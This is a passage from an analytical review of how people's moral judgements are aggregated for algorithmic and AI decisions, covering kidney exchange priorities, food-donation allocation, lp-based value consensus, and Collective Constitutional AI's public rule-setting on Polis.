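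Breaking ties by score made a large difference compared with breaking them arbitrarily. In 20 simulations of five years of daily matching, both methods matched about 62% of patients overall, but using the scores matched the highest-scoring type of patient nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring type. Almost all of the change affected patients who were already hard to match, either because they had blood type O or because their donor had type AB. The workers' opinions about drinking and age had little effect on other patients' chances.

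The algorithm also turns modest majorities into fixed priorities. According to the scores, about 60% of workers would choose a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily over a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank. If those two patients compete for one place, the algorithm always gives it to the younger one. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) used survey data from the same research group at Duke University to address such differences of opinion.

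Freedman and colleagues present their study as a proof of concept and do not recommend using these scores. A real exchange would need to consult patients, donors and surgeons, and the people judging would need expert advice, for instance on how skin cancer in remission affects a patient's prospects.

### Building a model of each contributor

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, worked with people who had a direct stake in the decisions. 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, collects surplus food from shops and canteens. Its staff choose an organisation, such as a shelter or food pantry, to receive each donation, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day, one staff member might have to place more than 100 donations. A fifth of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations.

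The charity wanted to distribute food more fairly, but this could mean longer journeys. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so the nearest recipient may not be the neediest. The researchers recruited contributors from all four groups involved and helped each of them to build a model of their own views:

1. The contributor chose between two imaginary recipient organisations 40 to 50 times. The organisations varied in up to eight factors, including travel time, local poverty and how recently they had received food. From these choices the researchers fitted a preference vector, much as the Moral Machine team had done.
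2. The contributor wrote a scoring rule by hand, giving points for each factor, and tried it on a few new cases. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to update the fitted model.
3. The contributor answered 50 fresh comparisons. A researcher showed them graphs of both models, labelled only X and Y, with each model's success at predicting those answers. They went through every case where the models disagreed with each other or with the contributor, who then picked the model that represented them better.

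Of the fifteen people who reached the last step, ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own rule. On average, the fitted models correctly predicted 83% of the fresh answers and the handwritten rules 78%, but accuracy varied a lot. One volunteer's fitted model got only 56% right, little better than tossing a coin.

Contributors didn't always choose the more accurate model. A shelter director preferred his handwritten rule, which matched 76% of his answers, to a fitted model that matched 90%, because he thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case reactions. Another contributor, a member of the charity's staff, had a handwritten rule that favoured poor areas and a fitted model that emphasised travel time. She chose the fitted model because she thought it was more realistic. So a person's vote can depend on whether researchers ask for principles or for decisions.

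### Unequal votes

When a donation comes in, each model ranks all the eligible organisations and a Borda count combines the rankings. Rankings ignore the length of a preference vector, so people with very predictable answers do not get extra influence as they did in the Moral Machine average. The groups, however, have different numbers of votes:

| Group | Models | Share of votes | Votes per model, out of 100 |
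|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 |

These weights are averages of what the contributors proposed in a workshop and in interviews. All but one thought voting power should depend on a person's role. *WeBuildAI* reports that nearly everyone gave the most weight to the staff, who run the service and know all of it. Nearly everyone, including the donors, gave donors the least or joint least, because their part ends when the food leaves their premises.

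The weights can reverse a decision. Suppose staff and donors favour one of two organisations while recipients and volunteers favour the other. With one vote per model, the recipients and volunteers win 14 to 9, but under the group weights the staff and donors win 57 to 43.

This is much more open than Delphi's hidden weights, but Baum's objection still applies because the researchers recruited the people who proposed the weights. All but one were white, and none took part solely as someone who eats the donated food. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients usually knew nothing about how the food reached them and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them.

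The project's findings are a reason to be wary of such stand-ins. The charity's staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some volunteers' models gave equal weight to the recipients' needs. One staff member realised that she had mostly been hearing from people who complained. Staff at a food pantry could be wrong about their clients in the same way.

A member of staff makes the final decision. The software shows them the twelve highest-ranked organisations and how each group ranked these on average, so they can see where the groups disagree. But the list often left out every group's first choice, and seven contributors asked to see those first choices as well.

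### What changed for recipients and contributors

The researchers tested the system on 1,760 past donations and compared its top choices with what the staff had actually done.

| Measure | Staff decisions | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality and 100 is one recipient getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
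| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The fall in inequality is weak evidence that the models reflected the contributors' values, because choosing recipients at random lowered the index even further, to 32. Staff tended to remember organisations they had used recently, and almost any systematic method would correct that. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence. Random choice would divide food between rich and poor areas in proportion to their number of recipients, and the staff's decisions had roughly followed that pattern. The models directed more food to poorer areas than either did, as the contributors had wanted.

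The test was a simulation that included only some of the practical constraints on staff, such as opening hours. It did not compare the chosen weights with equal ones, so it is unclear whether giving staff 46% of the votes made much difference to who got food.

The evidence on trust comes from interviews. All the contributors said that involving several groups made the system seem fairer and more trustworthy, and eight came to view the charity more favourably. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after learning that the staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, which mattered most to her, though she still thought the system was fair. The contributors had spent hours with the researchers, and one donor said he trusted the system because he had come to trust them. The interviews can't show whether people who took no part would feel the same.

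Lee and colleagues think contributors could gain little by misreporting their judgements, because each model votes on many unpredictable donations. This argument is convincing for someone trying to influence a single delivery, but less so for someone with a lasting interest. An employee of a small food pantry could exaggerate how much small size should count, which would help the pantry whenever food became available. A 2026 reanalysis of both projects' data compares how well different rules resist false reports.

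### People who change their answers

Both projects assume that a person's answers reveal a settled view. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking people the same kidney questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The larger of their two studies analysed answers from 52 people. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features in varying order to make the repeats harder to recognise.

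People gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time on three comparisons where nearly everyone agreed, but 86% to 88% of the time on three that divided the group. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer. People took longer when they departed from their usual choice, so haste does not seem to be the cause. They changed their answers most often when their other answers suggested that they valued the two patients about equally.

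Some respondents who switched their answers may have been indifferent between the two patients, in which case switching is consistent. But the choice would matter to both patients, and a survey that forces a choice records indifference as a preference.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible comparisons, and models of different people agreed on about 73%. The real gap between people's agreement with themselves and with others is probably wider than seven points, because each same-person model used answers from only one session, while the models of different people used answers from all their sessions. Even when artificial answers followed a fixed rule perfectly, models fitted to separate sessions agreed only 89% of the time.

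### What unstable answers do to an average

Suppose each person has a usual answer but departs from it at random a share *e* of the time. If a share *q* of people usually favour patient A, the expected share of votes for A in a single survey is

*q*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)*e* = ½ + (*q* − ½)(1 − 2*e*).

Random changes therefore pull the result towards an even split but don't reverse it on average. If *e* is 13.6%, the majority's lead shrinks by about a quarter, and a 60–40 split appears as 57–43.

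In a small group, chance can still change the winner. In one of Boerstler and colleagues' comparisons, people chose patient A 52.9% of the time and departed from their usual answers 13.6% of the time. The formula gives nearly the same percentage for A if 28 of the 52 people usually favour A and 24 favour B. If those 52 people were surveyed once, B would win a majority about one time in five and tie about one time in seven. With 5,200 people and the same split, B would almost never win.

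A large panel averages out changes in people's answers only if those changes are independent. A news story about a drunk driver could push thousands of people's answers in the same direction in the same week, and adding more people would not cancel the effect.

Unequal weights make a vote more vulnerable to random variation. The variation in a weighted total depends on the sum of the squared weights. With the food charity's weights, the total varies as much as it would with about 12 equally weighted models, although there are 23. Each model smooths out some of the noise because it is based on dozens of answers. But if one of the three staff members had built their model in an unusual mood, that mood would affect 15% of the votes on every donation.

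A person who wavers has less influence in the Moral Machine average. But in the kidney scores, wavering looks the same as disagreement between people, because each worker judged each pair only once.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study, with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers to repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. Models of people's preferences also became less accurate over time at predicting the answers of those who changed them most.

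Not all the changes looked random. Some people relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on, which may reflect a considered view that only a few things matter, or just boredom. Designers can't tell which from the choices alone. Averaging all of a person's answers makes sense if the changes are noise, but if the person has changed their mind, the average gives weight to a view they have rejected.

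Researchers have since put similar dilemmas to language models. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) and *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) both start from the finding that people disagree and hesitate over who should receive a kidney. The latter tests whether language models do the same or use strategies of their own. This matters to anyone considering replacing unreliable human contributors with a model, because the model's consistent answers may not represent people's views.

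### Reasoning that a weighted sum misses

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should get a kidney and why. Half of them used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't express. Some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it approached five years, when they thought the danger to the patient became serious. Some considered a patient's children only if the patient was young, since the children would probably be young too.

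Suppose someone gives patients 4 points for having children, regardless of how many. A linear model of this person's judgements must add the same number of points for each child. If it adds 2, a parent of two correctly scores 4 points more than someone with no children, but a parent of one scores only 2 points more. The model also ranks the parent of two above the parent of one, although the person is indifferent between them.

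Averaging tends to cancel out random mistakes in different people's models, but it does not remove this kind of error. If many people treat one child and two children alike, all their linear models will be wrong in the same direction. The combined system would then favour larger families even if none of its contributors did.

Freedman and colleagues largely avoided the problem by scoring each of their eight types of patient separately, which can capture any combination of features. This works only when there are very few types. Eight features with five possible values each would make 390,625 types, far too many for people to compare one by one.

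The food charity let people inspect their models, which is more practical and caught some of these errors. Five contributors preferred their handwritten rules to the fitted models, four of them because the rules handled the factors better. A fitted model might, for example, give steadily more points to larger organisations when the contributor did not think size should count that way.

Better models of how each person decides may also help. The models in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) first learn how a person treats each feature, for example by ignoring it or applying a threshold, and then combine the results using a standard rule. They predicted people's choices about kidney allocation at least as well as earlier models. Their main advantage is that contributors can read the rule learned for them and say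 whether they decide that way.

But some people have no settled rule for a model to find. Four of the 20 interviewees changed their minds while explaining themselves, and six expressed doubt about their judgements. One first said that a patient's future working hours should not matter, then used them as a sign of quality of life. The interviewers suggest combining discussions like these with citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group deliberates and tries to agree on a policy. This would let people work out what they think before anyone adds up their answers. However, after days of discussing kidneys, they may no longer think like the public they came from, so the result may not represent that public.

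## European values surveys: the choice between total and worst-case disagreement

The designers of the Moral Machine program and the food charity's system each chose one rule for combining people's models. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022) proposed a form of weighted averaging with an adjustable setting, *p*. Raising *p* shifts the priority from keeping the total disagreement with the result small to keeping the largest single disagreement small. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) developed the method further and applied it to 34 European countries and to a Dutch consultation on energy policy.

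### One formula, several averages

The method represents each contributor's values as a list of numbers. In the European data, the contributors are countries. One number, from 0 to 1, measures how far a country prefers religiosity to what the researchers call permissiveness, with 0.5 meaning indifference. Other numbers, from −1 to 1, measure how far an action such as divorce promotes or damages each value. The consensus is the list of numbers *c* that minimises

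*U* = [Σᵢ *w*ᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢⱼ − *c*ⱼ|^*p*]^(1/*p*),

where *x*ᵢⱼ is contributor *i*'s number for item *j*, *c*ⱼ is the consensus on that item, and *w*ᵢ is the contributor's weight. In other words, the method takes each contributor's distance from the consensus on each item, raises it to the power *p*, multiplies it by the weight and adds everything up. Mathematicians call this ℓp regression.

Suppose three contributors with equal weights report 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 on a single item. At *p* = 1, the method minimises the sum of the distances, which gives the median, 0.3. Any move away from 0.3 takes the consensus further from two people and closer to only one. At *p* = 2, it minimises the sum of the squared distances, which gives the mean, 0.47. The Moral Machine team used the same averaging rule.

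As *p* rises, the largest distance increasingly dominates the sum. If the consensus were 0.3, the third person would be 0.6 away and the first 0.1 away, a ratio of six to one. At *p* = 10, the ratio between their terms is about 60 million to one. In the limit, only the largest distance matters, so the best consensus is 0.55, the midpoint between the two extremes.

| Setting | Consensus | Total disagreement | Largest disagreement | Consensus if the third person reports 1.0 |
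|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| *p* = 2 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| *p* without limit | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

The last column shows what happens if the third person exaggerates. The setting that most favours the outlier also produces the result that the outlier can most easily shift.

Adding contributors reduces the effect of one person's exaggeration on the mean, but not on the midpoint. Even with a thousand contributors whose views range from 0.2 to 0.9, one person who changes their report from 0.9 to 1.0 moves the midpoint by 0.05. People with moderate views can also move it by pretending to be extreme. If a person at 0.3 reports 0, the midpoint falls from 0.55 to 0.45, which is closer to their real view. Once one person reports 0 and another reports 1, the consensus is 0.5, whatever the contributors actually think.

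As *p* increases without limit, the weights also drop out of the formula, so a designer who gives one contributor a thousand times the weight of another gets the same midpoint as one who weights them equally.

### What the setting changed in Europe

Interviewers for the European Values Study, a large survey programme, asked people how important religion was in their lives. Lera-Leri and colleagues used the share of people in each country who called it important as that country's preference for religiosity. They also used answers about divorce and about whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, separating the answers of religious and non-religious people. They present this as an illustration of the method, not as a realistic description of European values.

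| Setting | Preference for religiosity, equal weights | Preference for religiosity, weights by population | Non-religious people's view of homosexual parenthood, weights by population |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 | 0.187 |
| *p* = 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 | 0.059 |
| *p* = 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 | 0.015 |
| *p* without limit | 0.580 | 0.580 | −0.077 |

With population weights, the consensus switches from permissiveness to religiosity between *p* = 2 and *p* = 3. If the samples are representative, the figure at *p* = 2 means that about 49.5% of all the people in these countries consider religion important. At *p* = 3, the method produces a European preference for religiosity even though slightly under half of Europeans share it.

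Two outliers cause this shift, Georgia with the highest figure (0.94) and Czechia with the lowest (0.22). The worst-case consensus is their midpoint, 0.58, so the other 32 countries have no influence on it. Compared with the population-weighted result at *p* = 1, Georgia's distance from the consensus falls from about 0.50 to 0.36, while Germany's rises from 0.08 to 0.22.

Some of the published results are less definite than they look. With equal weights and *p* = 1, the consensus of 0.504 slightly favours religiosity. But 17 countries lean each way, and any value between Lithuania's 0.48 and Russia's 0.51 gives the same total disagreement. The direction of the preference therefore depends on which of these equally good answers the software returned.

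The worst-case setting has a similar gap. In 2022, Lera-Leri and colleagues reported a consensus of 0.234 for non-religious people's view of divorce, and in 2024 they reported 0.159. Both are optimal because the largest disagreement is about homosexual parenthood, not divorce. Azerbaijan and Iceland are 1.55 points apart on homosexual parenthood, so some country must be at least 0.775 from the consensus. Any figure for divorce between about −0.02 and 0.33 keeps every country within that distance.

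### What it changed in a Dutch municipality

In 2020, residents of Súdwest-Fryslân in the Netherlands divided 100 points among six energy policies and explained their choices in writing. One group of researchers used the answers to estimate how each person ranked five values, such as cost-effectiveness and self-determination, and which values each person thought relevant to each policy. The relevance estimates form a grid of 30 entries per person, with 1 for relevant and 0 for irrelevant. Another group, Lera-Leri and colleagues, then combined the estimates for 795 people, giving each person equal weight.

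At *p* = 2, each entry in the combined grid is the share of people who made that connection. For example, 45% linked leadership to the policy of having the municipality take charge, and 40% linked self-determination to residents generating their own energy. No connection reached 50%, so at *p* = 1 every entry is 0. In the worst-case setting every entry is 0.5, because at least one person answered 1 and another answered 0 for each connection. Only the settings in between are useful here, because a policymaker would conclude from *p* = 1 that no value is relevant to any policy, and from the worst-case setting that all values are equally relevant to all policies.

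The rankings show the same pattern. At *p* = 2, cost-effectiveness comes first with an average position of 2.14, protecting nature and landscape comes second with 2.53, and the other three values are level at about 2.9. In the worst-case setting, all five tie for third place. This is likely in any large and varied group. If at least one person ranks a value first and another ranks it last, the midpoint is the middle of the scale, however everyone else ranks that value.

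Moving from *p* = 1 to the worst-case setting helped outliers modestly. It reduced the largest disagreement about a value's rank from three places to two and raised the average disagreement by 8%. For the grid, the largest disagreement fell from 1 to 0.5, but the average rose from about 0.09 to 0.5.

### Whether *p* stands for an ethical theory

Lera-Leri and colleagues call *p* an "ethical principle". They describe *p* = 1 as utilitarian, because it minimises total disagreement, and the worst-case setting as egalitarian, because it minimises the disagreement of the contributor furthest from the result. They take the labels from González-Pachón and Romero, whose work on group decision-making connects the two settings with Jeremy Bentham and John Rawls. The labels depend on treating distance from a person's opinion as harm to that person, and they are doubtful even on that assumption.

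A utilitarian would choose the consensus that minimises total harm, which depends on how harm grows with a person's distance from the consensus. If being twice as far away is twice as bad, the best choice is the median. If it is four times as bad, the best choice is the mean, so a utilitarian should choose *p* = 2. The right setting for a utilitarian therefore depends partly on psychology, and nobody has measured how harm grows with distance for these contributors.

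The egalitarian label fits less well. Rawls was concerned with people who have the least income, opportunity and other basic goods, but the formula protects whoever holds the most unusual opinion. It would benefit a rich group with extreme views but not a poor group with average views.

The formula also uses the largest disagreement on any single item, and the person who has it may not be the one who disagrees most overall. In the Dutch grid, everyone is 0.5 away from the worst-case consensus on each of the 30 entries, a total of 15. The average person marked fewer than three entries as relevant, so their total distance from the all-zero, supposedly utilitarian grid is below 3. The published averages imply that at least four in five participants were closer overall to the all-zero grid than to the worst-case consensus. The worst-case setting made people's disagreements equal mostly by increasing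 them.

The same value of *p* can mean different things in different datasets. To help users choose, Lera-Leri and colleagues calculate a transition point, the value of *p* at which the consensus is equally far from the two extreme results. It was about 3 for the Dutch data and between 2 and 3 for the European data. With population weights, *p* = 2.5 counted as egalitarian for the European judgements of actions but slightly utilitarian for the preferences between values.

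In *Finding Our Moral Values*, Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025) offer advice on choosing *p* for participatory budgets, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. They recommend *p* = 1 when turnout is high and representative, and the worst-case setting when a minority needs special care, such as when replacing stairs with ramps. They suggest a value in between when poorer residents vote less, though they admit the right value is hard to find.

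The advice about turnout seems mistaken. Extra weight for poorer residents would correct the imbalance directly, whereas a higher *p* gives more influence to people with unusual views, who may or may not be poor. The ramps example has the same weakness. A wheelchair user needs protection because of what a decision would do to them, and a rule could provide that protection by limiting how much anyone may lose.

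### Which compromises people judge fair

The Nash product is another way to balance total benefit against equality. It multiplies the groups' benefits instead of adding them, which favours equality because a very small benefit to one group lowers the whole product. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked US adults to choose between proposals, some with the largest sum of benefits and others with the largest product.

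In each scenario, a health department had three proposals that would affect three equally large groups, for instance by making a medical visit cheaper. One scenario offered these savings in dollars:

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favours proposal two and the product favours proposal three. Participants picked the "best compromise". Some saw only the numbers, and others also saw charts of the sum, the product or both. Each of the four conditions had 102 participants, who gave 216 answers to scenarios where the two rules disagreed.

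Without charts, 54% of answers matched the product and 17% matched the sum, compared with 33% each from guessing. With charts, 67% to 76% matched the product and 11% to 18% matched the sum. People preferred the product even when the only chart was the one designed to display the sum. The charts also helped people understand the task. In control scenarios, where both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42% chose it without charts, compared with 64% to 76% with them.

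People may simply have liked equal shares, as in proposal three. Moore and colleagues tested two rules that capture this preference. One maximises the benefit to the worst-off group, and the other subtracts a penalty for inequality from the total benefit. Where either rule gave a different result from the product, participants preferred the product's result, however large the inequality penalty. So the experiment gives little support to considering only total benefit or only the worst-off group.

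This result may not carry over to combining ethical views, because the participants were dividing benefits between groups, which is different from measuring how far opinions are from a consensus. Multiplying benefits also requires a scale with a meaningful zero. If all three groups saved an extra $100 under every proposal, the products would be about 4.1 million for proposal two and 3.4 million for proposal three, which would reverse the choice. Money and waiting times have a natural zero, but a rating of how much divorce damages religiosity does not.

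In some datasets, the choice between sum and product also seldom matters. Moore and colleagues found that the two rules disagreed in 0.7% of 12,600 Moral Machine cases. However, they disagreed in 15% of cases in a dataset of everyday dilemmas, with weights for the values on each side.

### Letting contributors choose the setting

If *p* is an ethical choice, the contributors could make it themselves. In 2025, Trevorrow and Ajmeri, in *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed a method (HCVA for short) that works in three steps:

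1. Each contributor states how far they prefer egalitarianism to utilitarianism, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. The method combines these preferences repeatedly, at *p* = 1, 1.1, 1.2 and so on, until the result barely changes. It averages the results and selects the *p* whose own result is closest to that average.
3. It uses the selected *p* to combine the contributors' values.

Trevorrow and Ajmeri tested HCVA on the 2016 European Social Survey, with countries as contributors. The values were following tradition and having a good time, and the decision was whether to support a benefit scheme for the whole European Union. The method selected *p* = 2.5. To compare rules, they counted each country as a vote for the consensus closest to its own values.

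| Rule | Preference for tradition | First places | Borda points | Median disagreement (normalised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 | 0.35 | 4 | 27 | 0.318 |
| *p* = 2.2, the transition point | 0.35 | 7 | 70 | 0.062 |
| *p* = 2.5, selected by HCVA | 0.36 | 10 | 76 | 0.114 |
| Several values of *p* at once | 0.37 | 1 | 39 | 0.076 |
| *p* = 10, close to the worst-case setting | 0.37 | 1 | 18 | 0.651 |

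HCVA won the vote, but the options were nearly identical. The preference for tradition varied by only 0.02, and support for the scheme was within 0.02 of neutral under every rule. The median country was also closer to the transition-point consensus than to HCVA's. When Trevorrow and Ajmeri replaced the survey's answers about principles with eight artificial sets, the transition point won in seven, and HCVA won only when contributors' principles strongly favoured their own values.

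A more basic doubt about step 2 is that, if the published description is complete, the selected *p* depends on how contributors' preferences are spread out and not on which principle they prefer. If every egalitarian became a utilitarian to the same degree, and vice versa, each combined result and the average would become their mirror images, so the same *p* would still be closest. The survey result fits this suspicion. The method chose a setting only just above the transition point, even though egalitarian answers outnumbered the others by more than seven to one in Austria and were also in the majority in the other four countries whose figures the paper lists.

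The survey question measured the principles poorly. It asked whether differences in living standards should be small in a fair society, and the researchers counted disagreement as utilitarianism. But a utilitarian may want small differences because money does more good for the poor than for the rich. Someone who wants equal incomes may also think that the majority should decide moral questions.

Under HCVA, contributors can misreport how egalitarian they are as well as what they value. Trevorrow and Ajmeri note that people in a minority could falsely claim to be egalitarian so that their own values count for more. They set the problem aside by assuming that everyone answers as if they did not know their own position in society. Survey respondents do know their position, although their answers here had no consequences for them.

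### Several agreements instead of one

When people interpret a value in opposite ways, a single consensus may be a view that nobody holds. Abia Alonso and colleagues give the example of security, which some people associate with gun control and others with gun ownership. They suggest first grouping people who understand a value similarly, then finding a consensus for each group.

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for reaching agreements without a central organiser. Each contributor has a tolerance, which is the furthest they would let an agreement move from their own values. The method connects two contributors when the distance between their values is within both their tolerances. At each step, everyone's position moves towards those of their connections but is also pulled back towards their original view. Connections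 form and break as the distances change. The process ends with separate groups, each with its own agreement.

Within a group, the agreement is a weighted mean that gives more influence to people who care more about the value. In the paper's example, four friends rate the safety of travelling by private car as 7, 3, 3 and 1 out of 7. They give safety importance shares of 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. Each rating gets a weight of 1/(1 − share)², so the second friend's rating counts four times as much as the first's. If all four stayed in one group, they would agree on about 3.1, compared with a plain mean of 3.5.

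This rewards exaggeration. If the first friend claimed that safety made up 0.9 of what mattered, their weight would rise from 1.6 to 100 and the agreement would move to about 6.6. That friend would lose influence over other values, since the shares must add up to 1, and the other friends might leave the group. But someone who cares about only one decision might accept that.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on both of Lera-Leri and colleagues' cases, using slightly larger datasets. They set the tolerances themselves, giving everyone the same one:

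| Tolerance | Groups among 876 Dutch residents | Groups among 36 European countries |
|---|---|---|
| Tight | 45 | 11 |
| Medium | 8 | 2 |
| Loose | 3 | 1 |

At the tight setting, the Dutch result was one large group and many tiny ones, often of a single person. With eight groups, the differences were easier to interpret. Becoming a major energy supplier ranked first among the six policies in one group's agreement and last in another's.

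Of the two European groups, the mainly eastern one, which also included Italy and Portugal, leaned towards religiosity, and the mainly western one leaned towards permissiveness. One group's agreed ratings of homosexual parenthood were −0.62 for religious people and −0.38 for others, while the other group's were 0.11 and 0.32. The paper attributes the higher ratings to the more religious group, but this looks like a slip, because the country figures show the opposite.

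The new method left people closer to their own group's agreement than they were to the single consensus. This is nearly inevitable, since smaller groups of similar people are easier to satisfy, and groups of one would have no disagreement at all. The method's usefulness depends on whether the decision can be divided. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could adopt different energy policies in different areas, which would work if people with similar values lived near each other. If there can be only one policy, somebody still has to decide how much weight each group's agreement gets.

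## Collective Constitutional AI: public votes on a chatbot's rules

A company that offers everyone the same chatbot can't easily make a separate agreement with each group, as a municipality might. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which runs public consultations on AI, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The two organizations then trained an experimental model on the winning rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the project.

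Collective Constitutional AI built on Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI. In that method, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. A grader model picks whichever of two possible answers better fits a principle, and these choices replace human comparisons in training a reward model. Anthropic's employees had put together the constitution for its chatbot, Claude.

### Who took part

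A survey company recruited 1,002 people who matched US adults in age, gender, income and region. It could not match them by race because its tools did not track race. The organisers admitted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In a pilot without this filter, participants had submitted a lot of nonsense.

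The sample represents Americans who were already following the subject. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but meeting both conditions is much harder than having heard of ChatGPT.

Participants voted on Polis, an open-source platform best known for a consultation in Taiwan on how to regulate Uber. Polis shows people one short statement at a time, and they agree, disagree or pass. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. After 30 votes, participants could add rules of their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The published average of 34 per person looks like the number of votes per statement.)

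Nobody could vote on every statement, so Polis selected which ones each person saw. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, worked out from the source code how the standard software was meant to select them between 2018 and early 2025. The software favoured new statements and popular ones. Other things being equal, a statement with ten "agree" votes was 121 times as likely to come up next as one with ten "disagree" votes. A few early "pass" votes could also keep a statement out of sight for a long time, so a rule's chances depended partly on who saw it first.

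### Group-aware consensus

Polis sorts voters into opinion groups by how they vote. It treats each person's votes as a point in a space with one dimension per statement, then reduces that space to the two dimensions that capture the most variation. A clustering method divides the points into groups of nearby points. Here it found two groups, with 708 and 386 people before the organisers removed invalid participants.

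The group-aware consensus score of a statement *s* is

GAC(*s*) = *P*₁(*s*) × *P*₂(*s*) × … × *P*ₖ(*s*),

where *P*ᵢ(*s*) is the estimated chance that a random member of group *i* agrees with the statement, and *k* is the number of groups. This has the same form as the Nash product, with agreement in place of benefits. Each group counts equally whatever its size, so a member of the smaller group had about 1.8 times the influence of a member of the larger one.

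Suppose group A has 700 people and group B has 300, and everyone votes on three rules. The cut-off is 0.723, as in the experiment.

| Rule | Agreement in A | Agreement in B | Agreement overall | GAC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 69% | 0.18 | out |
| 2 | 100% | 70% | 91% | 0.70 | out |
| 3 | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | in |

Rule 1 has a large majority but fails because group B rejects it. Rule 2 is more popular than rule 3 but still loses to it. With two groups, a rule needs about 85% agreement in each, or at least 72.3% in one if the other is unanimous.

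*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is "a kind of rule by the majority". This is wrong in one way, since the formula lets a group of 300 block what 700 want, but right in another, since a group can't get a rule adopted without everybody else's support. One of the organisers' starting statements said that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, and nothing like it is in the final constitution.

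The formula also protects only minorities that the clustering finds. Suppose 100 of the 700 people in group A reject a rule that everyone else accepts. Agreement is 86% in A and 100% in B, so the rule passes with a score of 0.86. If Polis had put those 100 people in their own group, the score would have been zero.

The number of groups Polis finds depends partly on the order of events, because the software updates its groups as votes come in, starting each time from the previous grouping. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes in 112 Polis conversations and got the same number as Polis in only 70. In most of the others, the recalculation gave more groups. Neither number is the correct one, but the choice between them could determine whether a rule near the cut-off passes.

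### What the staff kept, merged and discarded

The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the statements, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything it judged irrelevant or impossible, which left 275. For example, it removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. This was reasonable at the time, but whether an AI system should inform on its users is a serious ethical question, and the results leave out the public's answer to it.

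Staff then ranked the 275 statements by group-aware consensus and took them from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution. They chose that number because they knew the training worked with a constitution of that size. This engineering precaution therefore set the cut-off for public consensus at 0.723, the score at which they stopped.

The rules that failed fall into two kinds:

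- Some had little support anywhere, such as "AI should be an ordained minister".
- Others divided the groups. One said that the AI should put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and another that it should put personal responsibility and liberty before collective welfare. Both failed.

If the rules leave out both sides of a dispute, the model will still get questions that depend on it, and will answer them from its earlier training or from whichever agreed rule seems closest. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model.

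Three people merged similar statements and settled their disagreements by discussion. For instance, they reduced ten statements about bias and objectivity to four. They also reworded every rule to fit the training method, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The finished constitution had 75 principles.

Merging duplicate statements affected representativeness by removing the extra weight that a popular idea would have had from appearing many times. Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, acknowledges that keeping the duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better, and its staff were unsure they had chosen well. The case for merging is that many people proposed a rule without having seen that someone else already had. Merging also stops anyone from gaining influence by submitting one idea in many different wordings, a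 problem that near-copies also cause for reward models.

The principles then counted equally, however much people cared about them. "Choose the response that is least scary" had the same weight as the rule against causing harm. Rewording also turned prohibitions into comparisons. "The AI should not endorse torture, slavery or cruelty" became an instruction to pick the answer that endorses them least, so one answer is picked even when both are bad.

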